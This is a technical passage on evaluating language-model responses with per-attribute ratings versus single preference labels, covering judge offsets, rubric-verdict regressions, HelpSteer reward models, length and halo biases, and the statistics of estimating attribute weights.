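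Taking attribute differences removes the level of the ratings along with the judge's offset, so a developer who needs a pass mark must keep the original ratings and deal with the offset again. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges erred in the same direction, rating lower than humans, when the meaning of a level seemed to depend on something outside the text. For example, the human raters may have compared an English learner's essay with other learners' essays, which the judges had not seen. A pass mark that works for human ratings may then be too strict for a language model's ratings.

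A weighted sum also lets a gain on one attribute make up for an unacceptable result on another. If A leads by one point each on correctness, completeness and clarity but trails by two on safety, D is +1 and A wins. To prevent this, a developer can reject any response whose safety rating is below a minimum before comparing the rest.

Such a rule depends on accurate safety ratings, and agreement between judges can make the ratings look more accurate than they are. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), raw agreement overstates consistency when most responses belong to one class. For example, two judges who each independently flag a random 5% of responses as unsafe would still agree on 90.5% of responses.

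A single label also hides why a new version of a model is better or worse than the old one. Suppose a developer compares the two versions over many prompts and finds these average differences.

| Attribute | New version minus old version |
|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.30 |
| Completeness | +0.25 |
| Clarity | +0.20 |
| Conciseness | −0.05 |
| D, equal weights | +0.10 |

The new version comes out slightly ahead overall, so the total doesn't show that the new version makes more mistakes. If a later version loses overall, the developer would need the attribute differences from both comparisons to see whether correctness began to drop with the earlier one.

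### Overall verdicts that attribute scores do not explain

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto to test whether a judge's attribute scores account for its overall verdict. In a single call, each judge made the five comparisons described earlier, considered how much each criterion should matter for the question, and gave an overall verdict on a five-level scale.

They then fitted a regression that predicts the verdict o from the five scores f(1) to f(5):

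o = β(0) + β(1)f(1) + … + β(5)f(5) + error.

A second version of the regression added the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, in case the judge combined the criteria in a more complicated way. R² is the share of the variance in the verdicts that a regression explains. The last column uses the better of the two versions.

| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
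|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .703 | .738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .518 | .554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | .459 | .481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | .369–.376 | .394–.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | .260 | .292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | .068–.101 | .095–.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

The extra terms added little, so the weighted sum's failure can't be explained by the judges combining the scores in a simple curved way. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics.

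Some of the unexplained variance may be harmless. The researchers told the judge to weight the criteria differently for different questions, which a regression with one set of weights can't capture. The verdict also had only five levels, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract an answer. These factors might account for much of the 26% left unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, but they seem unlikely to account for the nearly 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. In that case, the attribute scores explain very little about why a response won.

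The ranking of systems looked far more orderly. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counts strong preferences three times, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to produce scores like chess Elo ratings. After this conversion, the weighted sum of the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion makes the ranking look more stable than it is by forcing the systems into a consistent order.

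Averaging could produce much the same result without any illusion. Suppose the attributes explain 30% of the variance in single verdicts, and a third of that 30% comes from differences between systems. If the unexplained 70% is unrelated from question to question, averaging over 500 questions divides it by 500 but leaves the differences between systems intact. The attributes would then explain about 99% of the variance in the averages. A ranking can therefore be sound even when the individual verdicts are hard to explain, but someone who trains a model on those verdicts one pair at a time doesn't get the same benefit from averaging.

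The near-perfect fit also doesn't show that the ranking is right. If a judge favours one system and so raises all of its attribute scores, that favouritism is part of the variation the regression explains.

### Newer evidence on attributes and verdicts

The judges in that study date from early 2025 or before. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) reused the measure but tested the same four models. It treats √(1 − R²) as a measure of bias, then moves the scores closer together and adds random noise so that the measured bias is unlikely to shift them beyond a chosen limit. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method makes the scores less overconfident, but it cannot show what the unexplained part consists of. If the judge was sensibly changing the weights from question to question, the method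 would treat that as bias too.

Cao and colleagues tested more recent judges. Among 19 of them, two judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgments, and two that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. For one pair of responses, all 19 judged B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently about insight judged B more insightful, yet they disagreed about which response was better.

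The attribute judgments suggest that the groups of judges valued specificity and insight differently. From the overall labels alone, we might have concluded that one group had misread the responses. These results don't replace the regression by Feuer and colleagues, because they measure agreement between judges about an attribute, not how well attributes explain a single judge's verdict. Judges may also find it easier to agree on which response is more specific than on which is more correct.

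### The case for a single label

Attribute ratings are worth collecting only if they add information, and in *HelpSteer2* some added little. Correctness and helpfulness, whose high correlation was noted earlier, share 89% of their variance. The other attributes were more distinct, but Wang and colleagues found that annotators agreed on them less.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) |
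|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | .791 |
| Correctness | .943 | .793 |
| Coherence | .498 | .428 |
| Complexity | .181 | .427 |
| Verbosity | .060 | .548 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. Annotators rated correctness consistently, but it mostly repeated the overall rating. The attributes that could have added new information were noisier. Most responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, which left little real variation for annotators to agree on. Low agreement on coherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were careless.

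Wang and colleagues later trained one reward model on helpfulness alone and another on all five attributes. The first scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the second 92.4, a small gap for a test with 2,985 tasks. The five-attribute model scored higher, 85.5 to 84.2, in the category that tests whether a model can tell good responses from great ones. The result shows that the extra attributes weren't needed for this test, but it doesn't show that they were harmful. With a single rating, the developer also doesn't have to choose weights or handle conflicts between attributes.

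RewardBench has since become less useful. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe it as no longer relevant for the best reward models, which score above 95% on it. It also contains clues unrelated to quality. In its mathematics problems, for instance, the correct and incorrect solutions format their final answers differently.

The new dataset drops attribute ratings and instead has one preference, with a short written reason, for each of 40,476 pairs. Reward models trained on parts of this data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests. The same starting model trained on *HelpSteer2-Preference* reached 77.3% and 68.6%. A single label can evidently train a strong reward model, but this comparison doesn't test single labels against attribute ratings, because both datasets supply a single preference, and the newer one is larger and uses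 specialist annotators.

The results also show that a single score can hide a length preference. One reward model was trained on the English parts of the data and another on the multilingual part. The worse response is longer or more heavily formatted in RM-Bench's hard problems, and the better response is in its easy problems.

| RM-Bench result | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
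| Overall accuracy | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Easy problems | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| Hard problems | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Both responses concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Better response concise, worse response long | 59.8% | 78.3% |

The overall scores differ by only 2.5 points, but making the worse response longer lowered the English model's accuracy by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. Similarly, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) regressed judges' preferences on features of the responses and found a length bias in three models but not in a fourth. Accuracy alone could conceal this difference.

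Wang and colleagues argued in *HelpSteer2* that rating verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. That would be a good reason to keep the attributes, but the later RM-Bench comparison can't confirm the benefit because it doesn't include a model trained on all five.

The English model was also useful in training, despite its sensitivity to length. When Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model, the English one raised the language model's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, and the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. Language models judge Arena-Hard, so some of this advantage could come from the judge and the reward model both favoring longer responses.

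Rubric-based rewards have revived interest in scoring responses in finer detail. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, theory and experiments suggest that breaking an instruction into separately checkable items consistently beats a reward model that gives a single score. A checklist written for one prompt can contain requirements that five general attributes miss, so this finding is compatible with the RewardBench result. Training often still combines the checks into one reward, so the advantage may come from how the developer builds that reward rather than from keeping the parts separate.

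A reward model can also add detail by writing a critique before scoring. In the *HelpSteer3-Preference* experiments, this raised the best scores to 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, but each judgment took more than 100 times as much computation.

Attribute ratings can also look more detailed than they are, because a halo effect can make several of them repeat one overall impression. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared how people and language-model judges rated stories on several dimensions. People preferred the reasoning models' stories in 58.0% of their votes. The five judge configurations preferred them in 87.4% to 98.8% of decisive comparisons, averaged across dimensions. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model pair and dimension, the judges' rate was above the 95% interval for people.

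A single label would have lost little here, because those 18 results mostly repeat that the judges liked the reasoning models. Style may partly explain this preference, because stories with shorter sentences scored higher on most dimensions, with a correlation of −.70 between sentence length and engagement. The attribute results were still useful because their contrast with people's more varied votes exposed the problem.

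### Storing the attribute differences

A developer can store the attribute differences as a vector, such as (+1, −1, 0, +1), and sum them to get D only when something has to be chosen. Shared offsets already cancel in each difference, so summing doesn't remove any more of them.

Keeping the vector allows the weights to be changed without new ratings, as in the earlier example that tripled the weight of completeness. Different users can also apply different weights to the same ratings. Results from Sprejer and colleagues suggest that this could matter. They fitted a combination of ten judges' ratings to scores from simulated people, and it explained 69.3% of the variance in a simulated student's scores but only 44.2% in a simulated child's. They suggest that some of the simulated people rated more consistently than others, which would account for part of the gap, so it doesn't reflect different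 priorities alone.

Storing the vector lets a developer look for response-linked bias and halo later, for example by checking whether the clarity difference grows with the difference in length, but it doesn't remove those errors from the ratings. The original ratings, the judge's version and the order of presentation are also worth keeping, because the vector contains none of them.

### Estimating the weights from trusted preferences

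If people have stated which response they prefer in some of the pairs, the developer can estimate how much each attribute matters to them. Logistic regression fits the weights β(k) that make the observed preferences most probable:

log-odds(A preferred) = β(1)d(1) + β(2)d(2) + … .

If β is 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for clarity, a one-point lead on correctness multiplies the odds that people prefer A by 2.2, and one on clarity multiplies them by 1.5. The fitted weights also compensate for a judge who stretches the scale on one attribute, because doubling every difference on that attribute halves its β.

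Weights fitted to a judge's own choices, as in the study by Cao and colleagues, describe that judge's priorities. A developer who wants to know what users value needs to fit the weights to users' preferences.

Correlated attributes make the weights unstable. When two attributes usually favour the same response, the preferences contain little information about which of them people cared about. For two attributes with the same spread, a correlation of r between their differences multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²), exactly in ordinary linear regression and approximately in logistic regression.

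| Correlation between the two attribute differences | Variance of each weight, relative to no correlation | Labels that give the precision of 100 uncorrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| .60 | 1.6 | 156 |
| .80 | 2.8 | 278 |
| .943 | 9.0 | about 900 |

The last row uses the correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2*. The correlation between the differences in those ratings between responses could be higher or lower.

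The sum of the two weights is much easier to estimate than how that sum is split between them. At a correlation of .943, the variance of the estimated difference between the weights is 34 times the variance of their estimated sum. One sample of preferences might therefore yield weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for completeness, while another yields the reverse. Both sets of weights give the same prediction when A leads by equal amounts on the two attributes. But if A leads by two points on correctness and trails by two on completeness, the first set gives A an 83% chance of being preferred and the second gives it 17%.

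A developer could collect preferences for more pairs in which the attributes conflict, since those pairs show which one people care about. Shrinking the weights towards equality also makes them more stable. A developer could also merge two attributes that almost always move together, which loses only a distinction that the data couldn't measure.

An experiment can avoid the correlation by varying attributes independently at random, as *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) did with job candidates. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variance in Gemini 2.0's scores. When the job required attendance on site, a preference for remote work lowered a candidate's score by about 0.5 points, roughly as much as a mismatch in skills. This R² isn't directly comparable with those for Arena-Hard Auto, because the researchers set the attributes here, whereas those for Arena-Hard Auto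 were the model's own ratings. The attributes of a written response are harder to randomise, since making it more complete usually makes it less concise.

Yang and colleagues compare criteria in pairs, which avoids the problem in a different way because correlations between the ratings don't affect these comparisons. The weights then reflect a language model's judgments of what matters instead of users' choices.

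Weights estimated from data can also be misleading when an attribute rarely varies. Across 20 fits of their model, Sprejer and colleagues found that truthfulness, instruction following and clarity were consistently among the most important judges, and harmlessness was among the least important. But they measured importance by statistical significance, which depends on how much an attribute varies as well as on how much people care about it. If nearly all the responses were harmless, the data would contain little evidence about harmlessness, so it would be a mistake to drop a safety check because of its low ranking.

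Much of the improvement from fitting may not come from the weights. In the same study, the best learned combination explained 8 percentage points more of the variance than the plain average did, but linearly rescaling the average was enough to gain 4.6 of those points. Rescaling doesn't change any preference label, so only the remaining 3 points or so could affect labels.

### The cost of attribute detail

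A single attribute difference is usually less certain than the total. Suppose each rating has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and A is truly half a point better on all four attributes. Each attribute difference then has the wrong sign 24% of the time, but D has the wrong sign only 8% of the time, because the leads add up faster than the noise. A developer may therefore have enough data to conclude that A is better overall, but not enough to tell on which attributes.

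Separate calls for each attribute reduce halo but cost more, as the earlier comparison of judging methods showed. Human ratings are expensive too. For *HelpSteer2*, an average of 3.41 people rated each response on five attributes, and quality checks removed about half of the annotations.

Testing more attributes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests ten attributes for a change between two versions and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 40% when nothing has changed and the tests are independent. Testing each attribute at 0.5% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but the developer then needs about 70% more prompts to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the same size on one attribute.

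Halo complicates this correction because it makes ratings on different attributes rise and fall together. The tests are then not independent, so the corrected threshold is stricter than necessary. A single chance shift can also appear on several attributes, and a developer may mistake it for several separate findings.
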